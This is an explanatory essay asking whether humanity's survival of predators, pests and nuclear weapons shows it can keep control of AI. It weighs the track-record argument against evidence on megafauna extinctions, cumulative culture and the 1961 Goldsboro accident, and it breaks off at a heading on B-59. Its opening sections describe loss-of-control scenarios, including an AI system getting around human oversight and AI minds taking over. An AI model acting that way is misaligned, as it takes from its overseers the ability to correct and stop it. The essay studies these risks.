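# Does humanity's survival of predators and dangerous technologies show that it can keep control of AI?

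## What does the argument from human survival claim?

The track-record argument is that humans will keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) because they survived every earlier danger and stayed in charge of it. People mostly make it in reply to warnings about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic after a few months, wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

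Many people respond to such numbers by saying that they have heard similar warnings before. Nuclear weapons have not ended civilisation, the world has not run out of resources, and long before that, humans prevailed over lions despite being slow and soft-skinned. On this view, AI is another such danger, and humans will deal with it as they dealt with the others.

### The steps of the argument

Few of the people who argue this way spell it out. In full, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

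1. Humans met dangerous animals and built dangerous technologies.
2. They survived these dangers and stayed in charge.
3. Something about humans explains this (their intelligence, say, or their ability to cooperate and learn from mistakes).
4. The same thing will work on AI.

Therefore humans will keep control of AI.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that something about humans explains their record of survival, but people tend to leave this premise out. Without it, the record is only a run of good outcomes, like that of a driver who has got home safely while drunk forty times, and is as compatible with luck as with skill. The explanation must also hold for AI. If humans survived lions because they were cleverer than lions, that doesn't show that they could control an AI cleverer than themselves.

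### Surviving is not the same as being in charge

The claim that humans "survived and stayed in charge" combines two claims that need different evidence, because a species can survive without being in charge. Domestic rabbits, for example, are in no danger of extinction because people feed, house and breed them in large numbers. But people also decide where they live, which rabbits they mate with and, very often, when they die. Charles Darwin reported in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that domestic rabbits had considerably smaller brains than wild rabbits or hares, and attributed this to many generations of close confinement in which they had little use for their intelligence and senses. Whether or not his explanation is right, domestic rabbits thrive as a species with almost no control over their lives. If humanity ended up in a similar position under AI, population figures would not reveal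 the loss of control.

Control here means the ability to direct a thing, notice when it goes wrong, correct it and stop it. This is close to official usage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the wording that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". (General-purpose AI, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it, means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.)

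*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of control. A person may command the system directly, the system may work out what the person giving the command probably wanted, or it may act alone on its own view of what people would approve of. Developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. This can happen actively, when an AI system gets around human oversight, or passively, when people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have already done so. Passive loss matters for the track-record argument because it involves no conflict that humans could win.

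A broader definition comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who complain that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. For them it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They list what this takes:

- the ability to set goals, and to reset them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
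- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

On this account, control comes in degrees, and one group of people can have it in a situation where another group has lost it. Humans can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they rely on. So whether humans stayed in charge rarely has a yes-or-no answer, because it depends on which humans are meant and what they were in charge of.

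Dominance is also different from control. A party is dominant if its wishes usually prevail when its interests conflict with those of others. Humans dominate rats in this sense but do not control the rats in their cities.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below that level can take away some human control, and that such losses have long been possible, though people on both sides often talk as if only superintelligence could threaten human control.

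### Predators and technologies

The history behind the argument is really two histories, and they support it in different ways.

In the predator version, humans prevailed over rivals that they had not made and that had aims of their own. Darwin called man, even in his "rudest state", the most dominant animal ever to appear on earth, and credited intellect, social habits and bodily structure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a modern version of this claim when he says that humans will remain the "apex species". In the technology version, humans made the dangerous things themselves, and these things, such as warheads, had no aims of their own. The danger lay in accidents and in what other people might do with them, and if humans kept them in check, they did so through engineering, law and diplomacy.

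Neither history fits AI neatly. Unlike a predator, an AI agent is made by humans and runs on human hardware. But it also works towards an end over many steps, unlike a bomb, and if it is misaligned, that end is not the one its developers intended. People can easily switch between the two histories mid-argument and claim the support of both, though each covers only half of the case. Someone who cites the survival of predators has to explain why AI resembles a rival that humans can outwit, while someone who cites nuclear weapons has to show that AI is enough like a tool and that people did handle those weapons successfully.

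### The bet that an observer would have lost

Much of the argument's appeal is that humans have survived despite seeming poorly equipped to do so. At a public discussion at Harvard in 2009, the biologist Edward O. Wilson said that the real problem of humanity is that we have "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology" (Harvard Magazine, *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*). The New Atlantis' *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* explains the point about emotions by noting that our ancestors evolved to deal with local and immediate threats on the African savannah, whereas their descendants now alter the climate and cause mass extinctions.

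Wilson meant this as a warning and called the combination "terrifically dangerous". But the moderator had asked him whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, and he began by saying yes, if "we are honest and smart". Optimists and pessimists can therefore each quote part of his answer to support their view.

The best form of the argument starts from how primitive humans look. A few hundred thousand years ago, an observer judging the large animals of the savannah by teeth, speed and muscle would have bet against humans dominating the others, and would have lost. Today's pessimist compares a quarrelsome, short-sighted species with Stone Age instincts to a fast machine, and bets against humans again. The optimist replies that this way of judging has already failed in a very important case.

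An old version of this idea appears in the myth that the sophist Protagoras tells in Plato's *Protagoras*. The careless Epimetheus gives hooves, hides and speed to the other animals and has nothing left for humans, who are naked and unarmed. Prometheus steals fire and the crafts for them. These provide food and clothing, but wild beasts keep killing humans because people live scattered and do not know how to fight together. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again. Cities last only once Zeus gives everyone a share of justice and reverence. The myth is not evidence about prehistory, but it contains the hypothesis that tools were not enough and that the decisive advantage, which an observer would have missed, was the ability to live and fight as a group.

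Humans were never quite as helpless as the story suggests. Darwin agreed that intellect and social habits mattered most, but he warned against underrating the human body. Throwing a stone accurately takes fine coordination of hand, arm and shoulder, and he had watched monkeys fail at it.

The story of the lost bet shows at most that appearances are a poor guide to who will dominate whom. It refutes pessimism based on appearances, but it doesn't make betting on humans a good idea. Anyone who concludes that a program on a server could never get the better of humans because it looks harmless is also judging by appearances, just as the observer on the savannah did.

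### People who make the argument

Zack Korman, a security engineer whose start-up uses AI to monitor AI agents, gave one of the bluntest statements of the argument in an October 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*. Korman worried about human extinction from AI in 2016, when he was reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, but has since changed his mind. When the debate turned to a data centre holding a whole country's worth of Einsteins, he said that humanity could easily defeat it, and added, "I feel like I pick that thing every time." He thinks history is full of stories about how things could have gone badly but never did.

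The last claim is too strong if taken literally, since plenty of things have gone badly. It is true as a claim about extinction, but so is the same claim about any other surviving species. Korman does not rely only on this record of survival, though. He expects AI to do harm short of extinction first (the literature calls such events warning shots), which gives people a chance to stop it, if necessary by having the president order a drone strike. Shapira objected that he could not see who holds the big red button at all these companies, and that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world. Korman granted that AI might make life worse, but he wanted a reason to think that people could not then reverse it. This is a fair demand, and it identifies the disagreement well, because Korman's confidence depends on the harm coming in stages, with time to act between them.

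The Indian columnist Swaminathan Aiyar bases the argument on human inventiveness. According to the headline of his Economic Times column *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025), human ingenuity has "a fine track record" that should keep rogue technology in check. His examples are forecasts of resource scarcity and nuclear winter that did not come true, early fears about genetic engineering, and the economist Julian Simon's successful bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the 1980s. He grants that AI brings new problems, including disinformation and misuse. A day later, in The Times of India column *Will humans triumph over errant AI just like Ram did over Ravan?* (2025), he claimed more generally that predictions of doom routinely underestimate human adaptability.

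The metals bet is a good example for him because Ehrlich's side made a forecast for a specific date and it failed. Nuclear winter is a bad example because scientists predicted it as a consequence of nuclear war, which hasn't happened, so the prediction is untested.

Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, argues from past warnings that proved wrong. In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would surely destroy civilisation, and in the 1960s people feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. Neither happened. Miron concludes that predictions of catastrophe overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation. He allows that this time might be different, "but we would bet against it".

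His other four cases do not support his argument, because they involve people who underestimated a technology rather than people who predicted catastrophe. Ken Olsen said in 1977 that nobody needed a computer at home, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman dismissed the internet in the 1990s, and Steve Ballmer predicted that the iPhone would not sell. If their mistakes hold a lesson for AI, it is that clever people underestimate new technology, which is closer to what the people warning about AI believe.

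*Will AI Kill Us All?*, published in The American Conservative in September 2026, gives a candid account of the argument by a writer who is moving away from it. He practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then lived through forecasts of nuclear winter and climate collapse. Those warnings taught him to tell real danger from apocalyptic rhetoric, and left him sceptical about AI. "But that is changing," he writes. He now thinks that the failure of earlier prophecies is no reason to dismiss this one casually, though he wants the worried scientists to be far more specific. He also sees that humanity could lose without going extinct. Many people already file their taxes with software they do not understand and cannot check, and if humanity depended on AI for everything in the same way, it would be alive but much diminished.

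Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) also wavered. In *Artificial vs human intelligence*, they recall writing in May 2023 that humans were survivors who would probably outlive the doomsday scenarios. The film *Oppenheimer* then made them think about extinction again.

Some replies to the warnings resemble the track-record argument but make different claims. The editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* in The Indian Express places AI after nuclear weapons and rising seas in a series of apocalyptic threats that people have learned to ignore. It compares this weariness to that of a smoker who knows the harm and keeps smoking. The columnist in the Los Angeles Times contends that the AI systems now in the news for running wild are still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged them and stopped watching. That claim is about present machines and careless people, and its truth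 doesn't depend on humanity's record with predators such as lions.

### What the argument has to answer

Anyone who bases confidence about AI on this history has to answer four questions. The first is what happened, in enough detail to distinguish the dangers people controlled from those they merely outlived. The second is whether people survived because of intelligence, cooperation, good institutions or luck, and whether the answer is the same for predators as for bombs. The third is how much a record of survival can prove when only survivors can examine it. The fourth is whether anything it does prove also applies to AI, which humans build, which acts on its own, and which may become better than humans at the skills they used to overcome predators.

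## How did humans get the upper hand over predators?

For most of their evolutionary history, the ancestors of humans were food for larger animals. In 1924 quarry workers at Taung in South Africa found the skull of a small child who had died more than two million years earlier. The child belonged to the genus *Australopithecus*, whose members walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. In 2006 the palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger reported that marks in the skull's eye sockets match the damage crowned eagles do to the monkeys they eat. At Swartkrans, also in South Africa, Bob Brain found that two holes in another child's skull fit the lower canine teeth of a leopard.

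Leopards also ate early members of the human genus. Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo and his colleagues trained image-recognition models on hundreds of tooth marks, until the models could tell a leopard's bite from that of a lion, hyena, crocodile or wolf. They then used the models to examine tooth marks on the fossils of two *Homo habilis* individuals from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, a juvenile from about 1.8 million years ago and an adult from about 1.85 million years ago (Archaeology, *AI Analyzes Carnivore Tooth Marks on Human Ancestor Fossils*, 2025). The models consistently identified the marks as leopard bites (Rice University, *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues*). The bites don't prove that leopards killed the two individuals, since leopards also eat animals they find dead.

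Donna Hart and Robert Sussman built a general theory on such finds. In *Man the Hunted* (2005), they reject the popular picture of early man as a born killer. They argue that primates, including the earliest humans, evolved as prey, and that large brains and even speech arose from the need to avoid predators. Washington University in St. Louis' *Early man more wary than war-like, new book asserts* describes the book's early humans as wary, agile and cooperative. National Geographic's *Book Review* found conceptual problems in the book but agreed that predation matters in primate evolution. The fossils support the claim that early humans were prey much better than they support the claim about brains and speech. Antelopes and monkeys have also been prey for millions of years without developing speech.

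Early humans were not only prey. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* concluded that humans reached carcasses before big cats did at another Olduvai site, about 1.84 million years old. It examined butchered bones to test many researchers' assumption that early humans took their meat from big cats' kills, in which case the bones should carry the cats' tooth marks. Humans were therefore getting meat ahead of big cats in the same gorge, and at roughly the same time, as other humans were being eaten.

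### Fire, spears and groups

Fire probably helped, because leopards and lions do much of their hunting at night. In Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found burnt bone and plant ash about a million years old, though whoever left them may have taken the fire from a natural blaze. The oldest good evidence that anyone could make fire is a 400,000-year-old hearth at Barnham in eastern England, which Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues described in December 2025. The site also contained pieces of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when it hits flint.

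Wooden spears are about as old. A broken tip from Clacton, also in eastern England, dates from around 400,000 years ago. At Schöningen in Germany, archaeologists found whole spears among the remains of butchered horses. These were long thought to be 300,000 years old, but in 2025 Jarod Hutson and colleagues argued for 200,000. They also think the hunters ambushed whole family groups of horses at the lakeside, which takes several people who can anticipate each other's actions.

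Some archaeologists doubted that such heavy spears were any good for throwing. In 2019, Annemieke Milks and colleagues gave replicas to javelin throwers, who hit targets 20 metres away. Range matters a great deal against a predator such as a lion, which must come within reach of its victim to hurt it. A badly wounded lion may starve, so lions have good reason to avoid a group that can injure them from a distance.

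Group defence leaves almost no fossil evidence, so the case for it rests mainly on the behaviour of our living relatives. In the 1960s the Dutch primatologist Adriaan Kortlandt put a stuffed leopard in front of wild chimpanzees in Guinea, and they attacked it with sticks. If chimpanzees do this, early humans very likely did it too, and more accurately.

Later hunters went after the most dangerous animals. Gabriele Russo and colleagues reported in 2023 that a cave lion from Siegsdorf in Germany, about 48,000 years old, has a rib wound that fits a wooden spear. Neanderthals, a human species now extinct, had killed it. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a 2024 review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, gives evidence that people hunted mammoths by about 45,000 years ago. All these dates are minimum ages, because wood and ash rarely survive and the oldest find is seldom the first case.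 Humans gradually went from being prey to being the dominant predator over hundreds of thousands of years, and several human species took part in the change.

### How dominant are humans now?

The best-known measurement comes from *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015), which collected 2,125 estimates of the share of adult animals that human hunters and fishers, or other predators, kill in a year. The results depend heavily on the prey. Hunters kill about 6% of adult grazing mammals a year, which is roughly the rate of wild carnivores, according to Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators*. But they kill large carnivores at nine times the rate that other predators do, mostly for trophies, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). Fishing removes about 14% of adult fish by weight each year, 14 times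 the median for predatory fish.

The fishing figure became famous, but several fisheries scientists think it is misleading. Ray Hilborn, whose reply appears in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *the unique ecology of human predators*, points out that it compares humans with other predators one species at a time. Fifteen species in the data eat a fish called the round sardinella. Three of them take 71%, 44% and 40% of it a year, but nine take 1% or less, so the median is 1%, and almost any fishery looks very large by comparison. Hilborn instead compared fishing with all natural deaths, most of which are due to predators, in 223 fish stocks, and found that fishing killed about half as many adult fish. Jeppe Kolding, in the same collection of replies, found that human catches match natural predation only near the top of the food chain, among animals such as sharks and tuna.

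Their objection is sound for fish in general, but it weakens the claim about predators much less, because in Kolding's own figures human pressure is highest at the top of the food chain.

Other animals behave as if they know this. For *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (2023), Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues set up cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around the Kruger National Park during the dry season, when leaving water is a hardship. Animals about ten metres away heard lions snarling and growling, men and women talking calmly in local languages, dogs barking, gunshots or birdsong, all at the same volume. The team ran 4,238 independent trials on 19 species.

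The animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole 40% faster. Of the 19 species, 18 either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. Leopards, hyenas, giraffes and zebras all ran significantly more. Human conversation also frightened the animals more than gunfire did.

When the elephants heard lions, they sometimes bunched together and advanced as a group, and some attacked the loudspeaker. They never did this when they heard people, and left instead. Adult elephants can defend themselves against lions by standing together, but this doesn't work against humans with modern weapons. The lions in the experiment didn't run from either recording.

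*Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* summarises similar experiments outside South Africa, in which animals were typically 2.1 times as likely to flee, or to flee faster, from humans as from leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves.

Humans also hunt or capture far more kinds of animal than any other predator does. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people use 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species. Over the same territory, humans take about 5 to 300 times as many species as other wide-ranging predators do. The count includes animals caught alive for the pet trade, so it is a better measure of how many species people can catch than of how many they kill. Human use threatens 39% of the species used.

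An individual human is still not safe from a lion. Craig Packer, one of Zanette's co-authors, reported with colleagues in 2005 that lions had killed more than 560 people in Tanzania since 1990. Humans have the upper hand as groups with weapons, vehicles and game wardens, and a farmer sleeping in a field without that protection is about as vulnerable to lions as *Homo habilis* was.

### The large animals that disappeared

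Many of the large animals that prehistoric humans lived among are now extinct. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of land-dwelling plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more in the late Quaternary, the period that includes the last ice age. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. Many large predators also died out, including the last sabre-toothed cats, the steppe lions, the dire wolf and several bear species.

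Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested whether people or the climate caused the extinctions of large mammals. They identified 177 mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that died out, worldwide or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then divided the land into 229 regions and calculated the share of large mammal species each region had lost. They compared these losses with how much the local climate had changed and how long humans of any species had lived there.

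How long humans had lived in a region accounted for 64% of the variation in large-mammal losses between regions, while the best model based on climate alone accounted for 20%. In sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved, no region lost more than 13% of its large mammals. Losses were highest in Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and reached 78% in Uruguay. Losses in Europe and Asia, where earlier human species had lived for a long time, fell in between. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar changes of climate, but South America lost far more of its large mammals.

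Animals did worst where human hunting was new to them. One explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside human hunters, while American animals had no inherited fear of the skilled hunters they met. Sandom and colleagues also mention that the most vulnerable African species may have died out before the period they studied.

The climate explanation still has defenders, above all for North America, where people arrived and the ice age ended at about the same time. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a stand-in for population size. They reasoned that if hunting drove the extinctions, animal numbers should fall as human numbers rise. For the period from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, they found no such relationship, but found that large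 animals declined when temperatures fell.

Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt took their data from Broughton and Weitzel's *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018), which linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. The two teams differed in how they handled the uncertainty of each date. Critics then objected that no accurate measure of population exists for those years, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended their result in a reply. Because the two methods gave different answers from the same bones, this evidence probably cannot settle whether hunting or climate change caused the extinctions.

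Stewart and colleagues also tested a narrow version of the hunting hypothesis. Large animals breed slowly, so a small and fairly steady number of hunters could deplete them over centuries without the human population growing as the animals declined.

Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used a different kind of evidence, the genomes of living large animals. Genomes carry traces of past population size, and the researchers linked the declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens*, not to climate. In their review, Svenning and colleagues also found little support for climate as a major cause. These findings are not fully independent, because Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of the review, the genetic study and the 2014 analysis. Still, the contrast between continents is hard to explain without humans.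 Their role is well supported worldwide but less certain for particular species in North America.

Humans may have overcome large predators such as sabre-toothed cats indirectly, by eating their prey, without having to fight them. Zanette and colleagues note that modern lions have also declined partly because humans have used up their prey.

If humans did cause these losses, they dominated other animals but had very little control over the outcome. Hunters who depended on mammoths had no reason to wipe them out. They probably could not have known that they were causing an extinction, because the decline took many lifetimes and covered whole continents. Control came much later and only in some places, such as much of Europe, where people decided to let wolves live. Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues connect with greater public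 tolerance.

### Intelligence, culture or cooperation?

The track-record argument depends on something about humans that explains these results. The popular explanation is that humans beat lions because an individual human is cleverer than a lion.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested part of this idea in their 2007 paper *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans got 59%. Other tasks were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what a person was pointing at. The children got about 74% of these right,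 and both kinds of ape got about a third.

The children's age matters because two-year-olds have had little schooling of any kind. At that age, humans are not generally better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but they are much better at learning from other people. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because their examiners were human. Adult humans reason about tools far better than any chimpanzee, but that lead comes later, after years of learning from others.

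Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that no human is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage because they inherit cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. They often follow inherited practices without understanding why they work.

In 1845, Sir John Franklin led a British naval expedition into the Canadian Arctic to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island. The men spent two winters in the ice, and all 129 died. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his crews had the best equipment the Royal Navy could give them. Inuit had lived in the same area for at least 700 years. They sewed warm clothes from caribou skin, built snow houses, burned seal fat in lamps and hunted seals at their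 breathing holes. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to survive there, but they could not reinvent this way of life.

Franklin's expedition is imperfect evidence, because his party of 129 had to find far more food in one place than a small Inuit band did, and disease weakened the men. Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 with six companions, spent two winters there, learned from the local Inuit how to dress and travel, and became the first to sail the whole Northwest Passage. His smaller crew was easier to feed, but he also copied people who already knew how to live there, which Franklin's men mostly had not done.

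Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning more credit. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans succeed by working out cause and effect, as a tracker does when he infers from a few footprints where an antelope has gone. Somebody must also come up with the improvements that culture preserves. Boyd and his colleagues don't deny that humans are clever, and individual intelligence is necessary. But the tracker learned to read footprints from other trackers, and a clever human without such inherited knowledge is likely to die quickly on the sea ice or among lions.

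Cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because many animals cooperate. Lions and wolves hunt in groups, and the elephants at the waterhole stood together against what they took for a pride of lions. Humans are unusual in cooperating in large numbers with people who are not their relatives, and in teaching one another. Lewis Dean and colleagues showed in 2012 how cooperation supports culture. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it, although they had much less time. The children told each other what to do, copied one another and even gave away some of their rewards, while the chimpanzees and monkeys worked mostly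 for themselves.

So cumulative culture explains the record best, and intelligence and cooperation make it possible. It also fits how humans beat particular animals. Darimont and colleagues (2023) point out that swimming in schools protects fish from most predators but makes them easy to catch with a net. The fish would need many generations to evolve a different habit, while a fishing village can adopt a new net in one season. Similarly, lions in the nineteenth century faced rifles with the same defences their ancestors had used against spears.

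With only one success to study, however, researchers cannot fully separate the effects of three abilities that evolved together. No species has had human culture without human intelligence, or human intelligence without human culture, so nobody can check whether either would have been enough on its own.

### Other humans died out

Most early owners of the human toolkit are extinct, which complicates any explanation that relies on it. Neanderthals or their close relatives probably made the fire at Barnham and the spears at Schöningen, and Neanderthals killed the lion at Siegsdorf. Neanderthals survived several hundred thousand years of ice ages and large carnivores, then disappeared about 40,000 years ago. The Denisovans, their relatives in Asia, are also extinct. *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million years, far longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far, before it died out too.

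Researchers still argue about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Their populations were small and scattered, the climate was unstable, and *Homo sapiens* was moving into their territory. The two species also interbred, so most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA. The Neanderthals had long survived predators, but they did not survive a different kind of danger, which may well have been a rival with similar abilities and somewhat better tools or larger groups.

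"Humans beat the predators" therefore describes only the one human species that survives today, which is an observation selection effect. A Neanderthal 60,000 years ago could have made the same argument about lions and cave bears, with much the same evidence.

### Mosquitoes, rats and microbes

Humans have done best against animals that are large and breed slowly. An elephant is pregnant for almost two years and usually has one calf at a time, so hunters can eventually wipe out a herd by killing only a few more each year than it can replace. Svenning and colleagues found that extinctions were very rare among mammals under 10 kilograms during the period when most of the giant mammals disappeared.

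Humans have had less success against fast-breeding animals such as rats. A female rat can have a litter about three weeks after mating, and people have poisoned and trapped rats for centuries without getting rid of them. Jonathan Richardson and colleagues reported in 2025 that rat numbers had risen in 11 of 16 cities with good records and fallen in only three. Some rats have also evolved resistance to warfarin, the standard poison of the mid-twentieth century.

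Mosquitoes kill far more people than lions do, because they carry the malaria parasite. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *World malaria report 2025* that there were 282 million cases of malaria in 2024 and 610,000 deaths, most of them of young African children. People have known since the 1890s how malaria spreads. They have insecticides, bed nets, drugs and now vaccines, and they have eliminated the disease in some countries. But mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticides, and in parts of Africa the parasite has evolved partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the best drugs. Mosquitoes and parasites do this without thinking or planning, because they reproduce so fast and in such numbers that variants which survive a new insecticide or drug can spread within a few years.

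Smallpox is the exception, the only human disease that people have eradicated. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease gone in 1980. The campaign needed cooperation between countries on both sides of the Cold War, and no other species could have attempted it. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. The virus lived only in humans, so it could not return from an animal host. Its rash made patients easy to identify, so health workers could find them and vaccinate the people around them. And it never evolved resistance to the vaccine. Even so, eradication came more than 180 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796.

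The human record against rats, parasites and viruses suggests that how fast an opponent changes matters more than its strength or intelligence. Humans got the upper hand over predators by learning faster. Lions and mammoths were far stronger than humans, but their bodies and habits changed slowly, while people could teach their children and neighbours to make a better spear. The extinctions fit this, since large animals survived best in Africa, where they had had the longest time to adapt to human hunters. The malaria parasite changes about as quickly as people can invent new drugs, and malaria still kills more than half a million people a year. The second species argument, which holds that AI more capable than humans could displace them as humans displaced other animals, starts from the same history but makes humans the slower party.

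## Were nuclear weapons kept under control, or were people lucky?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of humanity's record with its own inventions, because a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The number of years without a nuclear war cannot settle whether people controlled these weapons or were lucky, because only survivors can count those years. Accidents and false alarms are better evidence because they show how close a fault came to causing a catastrophe.

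### The case for control

According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people in 1945 feared that nuclear war would soon follow unless the world banned the bomb or put it under international control. The world did neither. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that eight more states have since built the bomb, and that nuclear-armed states have gone through crises and even wars without using it. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

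The usual explanation is deterrence. If a country can still fire back after an attack, for example from submarines that its enemy cannot find, no leader can expect to gain by attacking it first. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, adds that leaders have come to see using nuclear weapons as taboo. The taboo helps explain cases that deterrence does not, such as why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it lost to an enemy that had none of its own.

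Both explanations concern deliberate decisions and are much less help with accidents. A president's fear of retaliation doesn't prevent a faulty satellite from causing a false alarm. Deterrence can even make accidents more dangerous, because it gives each side a reason to keep weapons ready to fire within minutes.

Governments also limited the number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost all other countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

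Arsenals also shrank. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, and treaties helped bring it about. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, a 1985 joint statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles, and for the 1991 START I treaty, which required large cuts in long-range weapons.

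In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code sent by higher command. Military officers did not always welcome the locks, because they wanted weapons that would never fail when a president ordered their use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock couldn't delay a launch, though the Air Force denies this.

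Washington and Moscow also set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", in 1963. During the Cuban crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs began to leak fuel over North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air in those years so that a surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. The plane lost a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, and three of its eight crew members died.

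As the aircraft broke up, the bombs tore loose much as if the crew had dropped them. One of them then went through most of the steps of a real attack. Its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and its fuse sent a firing signal on landing. The bomb did not explode because a switch in the circuit, which the crew had to turn to "arm", was still on "safe".

The other bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb buried itself in a muddy field. Searchers dug up its switch and found it in the "arm" position. Investigators concluded that the impact had moved the switch and also broken other parts the bomb needed to explode.

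Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the bombs' engineering, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought that a short circuit while the plane was breaking up could plausibly have armed the bomb, and that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo and made it public in 2013.

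People still disagree about how close this came to a nuclear explosion. The Air Force insisted in 1961 that there had been no danger of one. Its defenders can say that the switch existed to prevent an explosion without the crew's consent, and that it did. Jones's objection is harder to answer, because the breakup of one aircraft had defeated several of the other safety devices at once. Engineers who add extra safety devices usually hope that one will hold when another fails, but that only works if the same event doesn't disable them all.

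### B-59, 1962

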